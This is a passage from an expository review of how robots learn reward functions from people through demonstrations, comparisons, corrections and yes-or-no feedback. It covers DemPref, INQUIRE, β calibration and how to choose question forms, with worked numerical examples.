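In the random problems, the plan was close to the best after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served mainly to prove it. In the server problem, a few underlying quantities determine the 900 values, which partly explains why the method needed fewer than one question for every four values.

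The last problem comes from *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011). A computer guides someone through a task such as washing their hands, and can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The caregiver has to say how undesirable a delay or an intrusive prompt is compared with finishing the task. Calculating minimax regret exactly would keep the caregiver waiting, so Regan and Boutilier used a short list of candidate plans. They allowed the caregiver ten seconds to think about each question, and the computer used that time to remove plans that earlier answers had ruled out and add better ones. With a fixed list, the computer needed almost 35 questions to reduce regret to 20%, and it never reached the best plan.

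The problem had only 12 unknowns because its total reward is a sum of separate parts, such as progress, delay and prompting. Regan and Boutilier developed questions for rewards of this kind in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011).

In these tests, a program answered in place of a caregiver, comparing each threshold with a hidden true reward and always answering correctly. This matters a great deal for this method because a wrong answer excludes the true value and the robot never reconsiders it. If each answer were right 95% of the time, all 12 answers in the prompting problem would be right only 54% of the time, and all 60 only 5% of the time. A mistake about a threshold close to the true value does little harm, but an early mistake can do a lot. Regan and Boutilier allow the answer "I'm not sure" and name noisy answers as an important next step. Bayesian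 methods like that of Cohn and colleagues can recover from a wrong answer more easily, because it makes the true value less probable without ruling it out.

### What makes a reward hard to state

Regan and Boutilier note that people find it extremely difficult to express the strength of their preferences in precise numbers. A yes-or-no question is easier, but still refers to a scale. They point out that one can turn such a question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If the best possible outcome is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, "Is x at least 5?" becomes "Would you rather have the good plate for certain, or an even chance of the best outcome and the worst?" The person no longer has to think in reward units, but now has to weigh probabilities.

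Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, avoid asking for numbers in another way. Their method needs only the order of the individual rewards, and a tutor compares sequences of rewards during planning. For example, a family might say whether two everyday plates now are better than one good plate later. This is easier to answer than a question about units, but the family must again weigh the present against the future.

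People may also confuse an action's immediate reward with the value of what the action leads to. Turning left earns nothing in itself, so the correct reward for that move is 0. But a person who knows that the good plates come next may say 7.2, the discounted value of x when x is 8. The robot would then count the plates twice when it planned, and value turning left at 14.4 instead of 7.2. Regan and Boutilier recognised this problem but did not solve it. A reward-value query therefore requires no planning only if the person can leave the future out of the answer, which is probably easier for a finished table than for a step towards it.

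### Scores for real and imagined behaviour

Asking for the value of a whole attempt avoids having to divide credit between its steps. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) and *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) used a human expert's ratings to teach a robot to grasp objects. Grasping has no reliable automatic measure of success, but the expert could score a grasp by looking at it, without knowing how to move the robot's joints.

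The robot simultaneously learned to grasp and to predict the expert's ratings. It predicted them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the rating of a new attempt from those of similar attempts, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The robot could therefore practise using predicted ratings and ask the expert only about selected attempts. The 2015 paper adds a rule that gives priority to the ratings expected to change the robot's behaviour most. This resembles the expected-gain rule, except that a large change in behaviour does not always bring a large improvement. The learned reward function also worked for a similar grasping task.

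The expert can rate a grasp only after the robot has tried it, which is a poor way to learn that dropping a glass is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the person judge behaviour that the machine has only imagined. Their method, ReQueST, first learns to predict how the world responds to actions. It then composes four kinds of imagined behaviour:

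- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, to find cases where the prediction is wrong
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged before

The person rates each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The researchers assign a fixed reward to each rating, so the person doesn't have to think in reward units. However, the machine cannot learn from these ratings that one accident is ten times worse than another.

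In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a map and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started next to the goal in training and next to the trap in testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any of them while it learned the rewards, and its final agent never entered the trap. Methods that asked only about behaviour carried out during training did not learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks. But ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game that had the same starting conditions in training and testing.

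All the people in these experiments were simulated by programs that label any picture by applying a formula, so the experiments did not test how real people, who might not understand a blurred or impossible picture, would label imagined scenes. ReQueST can keep its scenes realistic, though this makes them somewhat less informative. Realistic scenes worked best in the racing game, but on the map the machine could learn about the trap only from behaviour that would have been impossible in training.

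*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects objects. People spent 160 hours exploring safely, so that the agent could learn how the world works, and 10 hours, about 6% of the total, drawing reward sketches, which are curves showing how well things are going over the course of a recording. The trained agent was competent, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training with an ordinary method. People can therefore give numerical judgments good enough to train an agent, at least for a task with a clear aim.

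### Foresight or a scale

The evidence for choosing between the two forms comes more from calculation than from experiments with people. Daniel and colleagues used a real expert, and real people drew the reward sketches, but they all gave scores, and nobody asked them for actions instead. The results for action queries and yes-or-no bounds count simulated answers and don't measure time or effort. Koppol and colleagues measured effort but tested neither form.

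However, a difference in units affects only answers about value, since doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. Suppose someone counts all rewards at half the robot's scale, putting the good plate at 4 instead of 8 and the everyday plate at 1.5 instead of 3. Asked which way to go, they still say "left", because 0.9 × 4 is more than 1.5. Asked whether the good plate is worth at least 5, they say "no", and the robot turns right. Telling them that the everyday plate counts as 3 should reduce this error, but their sense of the scale will still be limited, because people can tell only a few levels apart when they judge one item at a time.

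Action queries are therefore better when the consequences follow quickly and the person can see them, as in steering around a chair. When the benefit of a move comes much later, it is safer to ask about the result and leave the planning to the robot. Reward values also suit a robot that has to work in homes with different layouts, because it can use the same values to plan for each one.

Asking both questions can expose an error that neither would reveal alone. If someone says that the good plate is worth at least 5 and then sends the robot right for an everyday plate worth 3, the two answers are consistent only if their discount factor is below 0.6. Either they are not looking far enough ahead or they have overstated the value of the good plate. The robot can find out which by offering both plates at the same time, so that discounting doesn't affect the choice.

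## Demonstrations first, comparisons after: when the order holds

When robots learn from both demonstrations and comparisons, a person usually demonstrates the task first, then compares trajectories that the robot proposes. The reasoning is that a demonstration contains many decisions and can quickly narrow a wide range of reward functions, while a comparison can address exactly what the robot is still unsure about. Simulations and a proof support this order, and a user study found that one demonstration followed by comparisons can work better than several demonstrations. However, later work found that this order can be wrong when people make many mistakes.

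### What faultless answers favour

Jeon and colleagues let a learning program choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The program had to learn three weights, which represented how much a person likes or dislikes red, green and blue. It worked on grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, where the reward of a square was the weighted sum of its three colour values. It could ask about ten pairs of start and goal squares in each of four grids, and the researchers tested how well it planned in four other grids. A demonstration was the person's best path between the two squares, and a comparison offered two paths. The researchers ran the test with 50 sets of true weights and ten questions each time.

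The simulated people never made mistakes, so each answer could permanently rule out reward functions. A demonstration eliminated every reward function under which another path would have been better, and a comparison eliminated those under which the person would have chosen the other option. Before each question, the program calculated how many reward functions would remain on average after the best demonstration, and how many would remain after the less helpful answer to the best comparison. It asked whichever question would leave fewer.

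The program chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. It narrowed the candidates further and planned better than a program limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

A simple case shows why demonstrations come before comparisons. Suppose the only unknown is how much a family values speed over quiet, expressed as a weight between 0 and 100. The best route through the kitchen changes at 25, 50 and 75. One faultless demonstration narrows the weight to a quarter of the range, which gives 2 bits of information. A second demonstration from the same start adds nothing, because the person takes the same route again. But a comparison can use routes that nobody would choose to demonstrate. If the weight lies between 50 and 75, the robot can offer two routes that are equally good at a weight of 62.5, and the answer halves the remaining range.

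Jeon and colleagues saw their result as support for a procedure that other researchers had set by hand. But the result covers only people who never make mistakes, and they count a demonstration and a comparison as one question each, regardless of how much effort each takes.

### Starting from one demonstration

Real demonstrations cannot conclusively rule anything out, because the person may have made a mistake. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues therefore used probabilities in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). Their method, DemPref, describes a trajectory by a few features. For a robot arm, these were its average distance from the goal, height above the table and distance from an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot has to learn the weights.

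At first, all weights up to a certain overall size are equally likely. After a demonstration, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate by

exp(β × the demonstration's reward under that candidate)

and rescales. It then asks for comparisons and updates the probabilities with the usual choice formula. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the longer journal version, mostly uses a β of 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. With a β of 0.02, a candidate that gives the demonstration 50 more units of reward than a rival gains on it by a factor of only 2.7. The researchers thus treated demonstrations as rough evidence, but they set the value by hand.

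The update for demonstrations also leaves out the choice formula's sum over all the other trajectories, so a candidate gains probability if it gives the demonstration a high reward, even if it gives every alternative the same reward.

In simulations of a car, a lunar lander and a robot arm, one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. After one demonstration and ten comparisons, the system was as accurate as it was after 30 comparisons alone for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

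Three demonstrations worked better than one with the lander and, early on, with the car. With the arm, which is harder to steer, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of the arm demonstrations. But poor demonstrations should not worsen results on average if the robot's model accurately represents how poor they are. The model may have given the demonstrations too much weight, or they may have shared a bias that it did not include. Each setting also had only eight runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

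Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration in use during the comparisons. The robot showed it alongside two new trajectories, the person ranked all three, and the top-ranked one took the demonstration's place in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. For the car, ten of these questions matched far more than 25 ordinary ones after a poor demonstration, and about 20 after a good one. Part of the gain may come from the ranking itself, since in a separate simulation the robot learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five.

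### The argument for the order

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a proof that collecting demonstrations before comparisons provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The demonstrations provide the same amount in either order, but the comparisons can add more when they come second, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. For example, if a demonstration shows that a family wants candles, the robot does not need to ask about candles in a comparison.

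This argument requires the demonstrations to be passive, meaning the person would give the same demonstration before or after the comparisons. They are not always passive. A robot that can choose where a demonstration starts, like the program in the gridworlds, could choose a better start after some comparisons. A person who has answered 15 comparisons may also have noticed what the robot is unsure about and demonstrate that. The argument also requires the robot's model of the person, including β, to be correct.

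The proof also has a gap when the robot asks several comparison questions. It assumes that questions chosen one at a time after the demonstration will together provide at least as much information as any other series, but picking the best next question each time does not guarantee this. Bıyık and colleagues claimed in 2019 that such a series always comes close to the best one, but the journal version acknowledges that information gain offers no such guarantee.

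Even where the argument holds, it compares two orders of the same set of questions. It does not show that the person should give any demonstrations, since they could spend that time on more comparisons.

The researchers tested the order only in simulation, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons in each of four tasks. The robot did consistently better using the demonstration first than adding it later, but the differences were small. Leaving the demonstration out did much more harm, especially after few comparisons. The researchers used the best trajectory for the simulated person out of 500,000 randomly generated pairs as the demonstration, which is probably far better than most people could manage with a keyboard.

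### Training a real robot arm

Palan and colleagues asked 15 people to train a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints. The arm had to get as close as possible to a goal, avoid a block and stay low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers because both options gave a simulated learner about the same accuracy. Participants steered the arm with a keyboard, then watched both trained versions of the robot work in a changed layout.

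Most people thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and most would rather use DemPref again. The p-value for both questions was 0.0201, which the researchers' test gives for a vote of 12 to 3. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations did not reach for the goal. It had learned to put avoiding the block above almost everything else, and in one test layout the block was closer to the arm than in training.

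People did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about waiting, because the robot took about 45 seconds to work out each comparison, or more than 11 minutes for all 15.

The study is good evidence that 15 comparisons can be more useful than four extra demonstrations when the robot's controls are awkward. It does not test whether the order matters, because nobody made the comparisons first or trained the robot with comparisons alone.

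### Questions that people can answer

One participant also found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons. The robot had chosen them by volume removal, a common method at the time. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each reward function by the probability of that answer given that function. Before rescaling, these products sum to less than one, and volume removal picks the question with the largest expected drop in this sum. With two options, the expected drop is at most one half, which it reaches whenever the robot considers the two answers equally likely.

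Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical trajectories reaches this maximum. The person is equally likely to pick either one under every reward function, so either answer halves the probability of every reward function, and rescaling restores what the robot believed before. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the computer's search usually stops at another question before it finds this useless one.

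They replaced it with information gain, which subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. In their example, a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate may ask about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. To put numbers on this, suppose the family's favourite speed is equally likely to be 3 or 7, the reward falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the favourite, and β is 1.

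| Speeds on offer | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 50% |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. But people would pick the speed closer to their favourite only 55% of the time when offered 4.9 and 5.1, compared with 98% of the time when offered 3 and 7. If people never erred, they would have no uncertainty about their answers, and the question about 4.9 and 5.1 would be just as good. That is why Jeon and colleagues could select questions by the number of remaining candidates without this problem.

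Bıyık and colleagues then compared the two rules with real people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the Fetch arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart, and people preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

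An "about equal" button lets people avoid choosing when a question is hard. In the researchers' model, a person presses it 46% of the time when two options are identical and 4% of the time when one is better by four units. The button reduced wrong answers in simulations, but the robot still learned faster with information gain than with volume removal.

The robot can also take effort into account by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain and stopping when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Someone then has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the family's time. The researchers tested this rule only in simulation, and mostly with a penalty that favoured pairs differing in one main feature, not with measured time or effort. Easy questions can also lead people to think that the robot has not understood what it has in fact learned, according to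 Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021).

### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

DemPref is based on the idea that comparisons are more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are also more informative when β is low, even if β is the same for both forms. They used a small artificial world to explain why.

Suppose a family cares only about candles or only about flowers, and either likes or dislikes them. That makes four possible reward functions, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The family can choose from 44 tables. Four are bold: one full of candles, one with none at all, and the same two for flowers. The other 40 are mild, ten toned-down versions of each bold table. A bold table is worth 3 if it matches the family's taste and −3 if it is the opposite. A mild table is worth 1 or −1 in the same cases. Any table based on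 the decoration they don't care about is worth 0.5.

Ghosal and colleagues plotted a case in which the two forms are equally informative near β = 1, but did not list the numbers behind it. The illustrative numbers used here give a crossover at almost the same β.

| β | Chance that the demonstrator picks a bold table | Information from a demonstration (bits) | Information from comparing the two bold candle tables (bits) |
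|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.56 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, demonstrating a bold table supplies 1.25 bits and demonstrating a mild one supplies 0.23, but the person picks a mild table 73% of the time because there are so many of them. A comparison between the two bold candle tables excludes the mild ones. The answer is almost certain to be right if the family cares about candles, but equally likely to go either way if they care about flowers, so the comparison can never supply more than half a bit on average.

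Whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative depends on how many things the family might care about. With ten possible interests instead of two, the same kind of comparison could give at most 0.1 bits. With only one, a comparison would be more informative than a demonstration at every β.

Ghosal and colleagues analysed only comparisons between opposites, so the best comparison supplies at least as much information as they calculated. In this example, the robot could instead ask the person to compare the table full of candles with the one full of flowers. That would supply 0.71 bits at β = 1 and raise the crossover to about β = 1.3. At β = 2, a demonstration supplies 1.56 bits and this comparison 0.97, but the comparison would still give more information per minute if the demonstration took more than 1.6 times as long.

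This doesn't contradict the argument about order. If the robot is going to receive a demonstration anyway, it can still use that demonstration to choose better comparisons. But if it has to choose what to ask for, a low β can make a comparison the better first question. The people in the gridworlds make no mistakes, which corresponds to an infinite β.

### Estimating β from known rewards

The best form of question depends on β, so a robot needs a value for β before it can choose. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration method fits β to answers about known reward functions. In simulations with five answers for each of four functions, the average error in β was about 0.05 or 0.06 for each form.

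For comparisons, β can be simple to calculate. If one option is always better by one unit and the person picks it eight times out of ten, the β that makes these answers most probable is ln(8/2), or about 1.4. With so few answers, the estimate is rough. Nine correct answers out of ten would give 2.2, and seven would give 0.85. If the person makes no mistakes, the best-fitting β is infinite, so calibration needs some questions hard enough to cause errors.

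If the robot overestimates β, a single mistake can mislead it badly. Suppose it is deciding between the family's true reward function and a false one. In five comparisons, a person picks the table that is better by half a unit under the true function and worse by half a unit under the false one. In a sixth, they mistakenly pick a table that is three units worse under the true function and half a unit better under the false one. If the robot assumes a β of 0.5, it still favours the true function, by 1.1 to 1. If it assumes a β of 3, it favours the false one by 3.7 to 1, because a person with such a high β would almost never make so large a mistake.

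With a β that is too low, the robot mainly stays unsure for longer. Under the choice formula, a reward function explains an answer better if it makes the chosen option win by a wide margin, even when the true margin is narrow. Ghosal and colleagues' proof is therefore not quite right in concluding that the true reward function remains among the best explanations of a faultless person's answers, whatever β the robot assumes. In their simulations, a low β did little harm to the robot's behaviour but increased the error in the reward values, which could matter if someone wants to reuse them in another home.

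The advice to err on the low side also applies only to interpreting answers. When a robot chooses between forms, underestimating β can keep it from choosing the best one. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, in which a person chooses when to halt the robot. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three learned much better if it used the correct values to choose its questions. In another, the robot assumed 10 for every form when the true values were all 1 or less, and the correct values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

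### A bias that β cannot absorb

Calibration works only if the β estimated under one reward function also describes the person under another, and it may not if the person is optimistic. Suppose carrying all the plates in one tall stack saves time worth 1 unit, and the stack falls one time in ten. An optimist believes it falls one time in a hundred.

In the calibration phase, the robot tells this person that a fall costs 5 units. The tall stack is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so the optimist is right to carry it every time, and the fitted β is very high. At home, a fall really costs the family 30 units, and the tall stack is worth 1 − 3 = −2. The optimist still expects 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and carries it. Because the fitted β is high, the robot trusts this choice and concludes that a fall costs less than 10. If the calibration had used a cost of 30, the person would have chosen wrongly every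 time, the fitted β would have been zero, and the robot would have learned nothing from the demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues observed the same problem in their gridworlds. For optimistic demonstrators, the best-fitting β varied greatly between reward functions, and when optimism was strong, no reward function came close to explaining the behaviour. This helps explain why fitting β did not improve what the robot learned from these demonstrators.

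β was much more consistent for short-sighted demonstrators. But when people were extremely short-sighted, all the candidate reward functions explained their behaviour about equally well, so a consistent β was not enough to identify the true one.

### Seven people and a sliding marker

Ghosal and colleagues tested their advice on seven people, who moved a marker across a grid of 100 squares in four colours. The screen showed how much each colour was worth, and reaching the goal earned 250 points. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β to the answers for four of the functions and tested how well the robot learned the fifth.

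They had deliberately made demonstrating hard. The marker moved six times a second, and if the person did not press a key in time, it kept moving in its last direction. Comparisons had no time limit. The screen showed both paths and the number of steps on each colour, so a patient person could work out the better path by arithmetic.

Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations compared with using a default value of 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The strongest evidence of a benefit came when the robot could choose between the two forms (p = 0.0001). However, the 35 tests came from only seven people, so these p-values are too small if the analysis treated the tests as independent.

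The study shows that a robot can benefit from knowing which form of question a person finds difficult. It does not show how much reliability differs in ordinary use, because the researchers created the difference through the controls. It also cannot confirm that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at the same β, since people were much more reliable when comparing.

Ghosal and colleagues did not measure effort either, and they leave the time and mental load of each form to future work. A robot that estimated these along with β would not need a fixed order. It could choose the form of each question as it learned, as the INQUIRE system does.

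## Robots that choose the form of each question

A robot that chooses the form of each question as it learns has to estimate how much information a demonstration and a comparison would each provide before it asks for either. Jeon and colleagues suggested picking the form with the highest information gain and tried this with two forms. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to four forms and gave each one a cost. The four are demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no rewards, in which the person approves or disapproves of a single trajectory.

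### How INQUIRE picks a question

INQUIRE repeats five steps:

1. Draw a sample of candidate reward functions. Each is a set of weights for features such as speed or distance from the goal.
2. Generate trajectories from the robot's current starting point by choosing actions at random.
3. For each form, calculate how probable every answer would be under every candidate, and find the question with the highest information gain.
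4. Divide each form's best gain by the logarithm of its cost, and ask the question with the highest result.
5. Add the answer to the earlier ones, and find new candidates that make all the answers together as probable as possible.

INQUIRE treats every answer as a statement that some trajectories are better than others, so it can use the choice formula for all four forms of question.

| Form | What the robot offers | What the answer means |
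|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A starting point | The person's trajectory is better than all the others |
| Correction | One trajectory | The changed trajectory is better than the robot's |
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The chosen one is better than the other |
| Yes-or-no reward | One trajectory | "Yes" means it is better than the rest, and "no" means the rest are better |

The program calculates exp(β × reward) once for each trajectory under each candidate and reuses the results for every form. This makes it practical to search all four forms before each question.

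The published formula for corrections is not quite comparable with the others. For each possible correction, it gives the probability that the corrected trajectory is better than the robot's proposal. If ten possible corrections are all exactly as good as the proposal, each gets a probability of 0.5, and the total is 5 instead of 1. Unless the program rescales these numbers, it will tend to overestimate the information in a correction.

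The robot's uncertainty also depends on when the program stops adjusting its weights in step 5. The program starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually to fit the answers better. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, a thesis by one of INQUIRE's developers, explains that the program stops early to keep the candidates spread out. Stopping at a different point would change the spread and could change the calculated gains.

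### What INQUIRE asked for

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks, with 20 questions in each of ten runs. They first assumed that every form of question took the same effort to answer.

| Task | Weights to learn | Forms chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a set of weights directly | 8 | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons |
| Controlling a simple moving system | 8 | One demonstration, then comparisons |
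| Landing a lunar lander | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons with an occasional demonstration |
| Placing toppings on a pizza | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons |

The first task did not allow demonstrations, because demonstrating the best weights would have given away the answer. In the other three tasks, INQUIRE arrived at nearly the same order that earlier researchers had set by hand.

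Fitzgerald and colleagues compared INQUIRE with programs that used only one form of question and with DemPref, which asked for three demonstrations and then comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE learned the most accurate weights and performed best. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 questions had to start from the same situation. Repeated demonstrations add little in that case, and INQUIRE could switch to another form.

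The INQUIRE paper concludes that adapting the form of each question works better than following a fixed order. The comparison with DemPref doesn't establish this, because the two systems also differed in other ways. DemPref asked for three demonstrations, while INQUIRE usually asked for one. DemPref also selected comparisons by volume removal, which can produce questions from which the robot learns nothing. A fairer test would use a baseline that asks for one demonstration and then chooses comparisons by information gain. In two of the tasks, that baseline would have chosen the same forms as INQUIRE.

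INQUIRE used a wider mix of forms and asked more yes-or-no questions when the assumed effort was 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question. It asked the yes-or-no questions at the start for the moving system, in the middle for the direct estimation of weights, and throughout for the lander. INQUIRE also learned the most per unit of effort on average, but this result uses the same assumed effort values that guided its choices.

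### What the logarithm does to the costs

A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no question on this scale. If INQUIRE divided information by cost, a demonstration would need to supply more than four times as much information to be chosen. But it divides by the logarithm of the cost, and

ln 20 / ln 5 = 3.00 / 1.61 ≈ 1.86

so a demonstration needs only 1.86 times as much. A correction needs 1.68 times as much as a yes-or-no question instead of 3, and a comparison 1.43 times instead of 2.

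The two rules can therefore pick different questions. Suppose the best question in each form has the following information gain.

| Form | Cost | Information gain (bits) | Gain / ln(cost) | Gain / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.100 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.093 |
| Comparison | 10 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.090 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 5 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.140 |

INQUIRE would ask for the demonstration, but a robot using the plain ratio would ask the yes-or-no question. Four yes-or-no questions take the same effort as one demonstration and would yield 2.8 bits instead of 2.0, if the later questions were as informative as the first. The plain ratio is the more natural rule if the aim is to learn as much as possible from a limited amount of effort. Fitzgerald and colleagues do not explain why they chose the logarithm.

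The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If costs are in minutes, converting them to seconds doesn't change the person's effort, but the costs become 1,200 for a demonstration and 300 for a yes-or-no question. The demonstration then needs only 1.24 times as much information as the yes-or-no question. If the unit is five minutes, the yes-or-no question has a cost of 1, and the formula divides by zero because ln 1 = 0. If the unit is six minutes, the yes-or-no question has a cost below 1, and the other forms have costs above 1. The logarithm of its cost is then negative, so it scores below the other three however informative it is. The plain ratio gives the same ranking in any unit.

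### Faultless teachers and assumed costs

The teachers in all of these tests were simulated. For a demonstration, the program returned the best trajectory from a random sample, and for a comparison it always picked the better option. It approved any trajectory whose reward was at least as high as that of 75% of random ones. Real people make mistakes, and Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that mistakes matter more in some forms of question than in others. A mediocre demonstration still shows roughly what the person wants, but a mistaken "no" gives the robot the opposite of the correct answer.

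INQUIRE nevertheless used a β of 20 for all four forms. In the task of estimating weights directly, where rewards lie between −1 and 1, this means a person would pick the better of two options 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 0.1 and 98% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend trying a separate β for each form, as Ghosal and colleagues did.

A question that takes little effort to answer can still be a poor choice if people often answer it wrongly. In the example above, suppose people answer the yes-or-no question correctly only 80% of the time. The answer then provides at most 0.28 bits of information, and the gain per unit of effort falls from 0.140 to 0.056, the lowest of the four. A robot that assumed near-perfect answers would still rank this question first.

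Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs by hand as an example and expected them to vary between applications. They gave demonstrations the highest cost, although people in the lunar-lander study by Koppol and colleagues had found demonstrating among the easiest forms and comparing slower. Reversing two costs can change which form INQUIRE chooses. Suppose a demonstration would supply 0.8 bits and a comparison 0.7. With INQUIRE's costs of 20 for the demonstration and 10 for the comparison, the comparison scores higher, by 0.30 to 0.27. If those costs are reversed, the demonstration scores higher, by 0.35 to 0.23.

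The effort a question takes and the reliability of the answers can also change while a person is answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests adjusting the form of the questions during a session because fatigue may make people less reliable. INQUIRE uses fixed values for effort and reliability (β).

### Eleven people and a robot that chose

Callaghan later tested a similar system with people. It chose among the same four forms by information gain alone. In simulations of a harder, six-feature version of the pizza task, choosing among the forms worked no better than using demonstrations alone. The table shows how close the program came to the teacher's ideal after 20 questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

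| What the program learned | Corrections only | Yes-or-no only | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weight for each feature | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| A weight and a target value for each feature | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.998 | 0.93 |

A target value might be the share of the pizza that toppings should cover. Each figure is an average of ten sessions, so chance could explain the gap between 0.998 and 0.93. But when demonstrations are error-free and take no extra effort, a robot has little reason to ask for anything else.

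Eleven people then taught both versions, with ten questions per session. Both versions learned the pizza task. With the lunar lander, the version that learned only weights improved at first but got worse as the session went on. It mostly asked for corrections first and comparisons later. Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. The study had no group that used a single form or a fixed order, so it does not show whether choosing the form helped these people teach.

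The program's choice of form depends on the available trajectories as well as on the person and the task. Generating new lander trajectories took minutes per question, which was too slow for a live session, so Callaghan used a stored set of 2,200. In the earlier simulations, which generated new trajectories for every question, the program had almost always asked for demonstrations of the landing. When Callaghan repeated the simulations with the stored set, the program used a wider mix of forms, much as it did with people, and learned less well.

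### Allowing for questions that get no answer

A person may also ignore a question. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a rule that takes this into account for a robot learning to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. Each form gets the score

chance of an answer / (remaining gap × cost)

plus a bonus that shrinks each time the person answers in that form. The gap measures how far the robot's predictions were from the person's answers after it last learned from that form. The bonus makes the robot try forms it has rarely used.

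This rule uses the effort itself instead of its logarithm. If the gaps are equal, a form that takes 5 units of effort and gets an answer half the time scores the same, before the bonus, as one that takes 10 and always gets an answer. Someone has to supply the effort values and the chances of an answer in advance, and the method assumes that every answer is correct.

In four simulated tasks, the rule did at least as well as the alternatives, including always using the form that took the least human effort and always using the one most likely to get an answer. Corrections worked well on their own but required constant supervision. The best order for using the forms varied between tasks. When the robot had to push a box, asking for the right action before asking for corrections produced fewer side effects with a small feedback budget. When it had to get past vases and could not avoid all damage,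 starting with corrections worked better. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that working out the right order in advance is often impractical, which is the best argument for letting the robot choose. They have yet to test the method with people.

### Finding what the demonstrations left unclear

In two robot studies from 2026, the robot works out after a few demonstrations which features the person neglected, and tells the person what it is unsure about. It then asks for more demonstrations in one study and for comparisons in the other.

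The method for finding neglected features comes from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, who call their system ASQ. A person carrying a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or simply wasn't paying attention to it. In the model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

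exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the value of feature i in the demonstration, wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and wᵢ affects the demonstrations. If either is zero, the demonstrations look the same.

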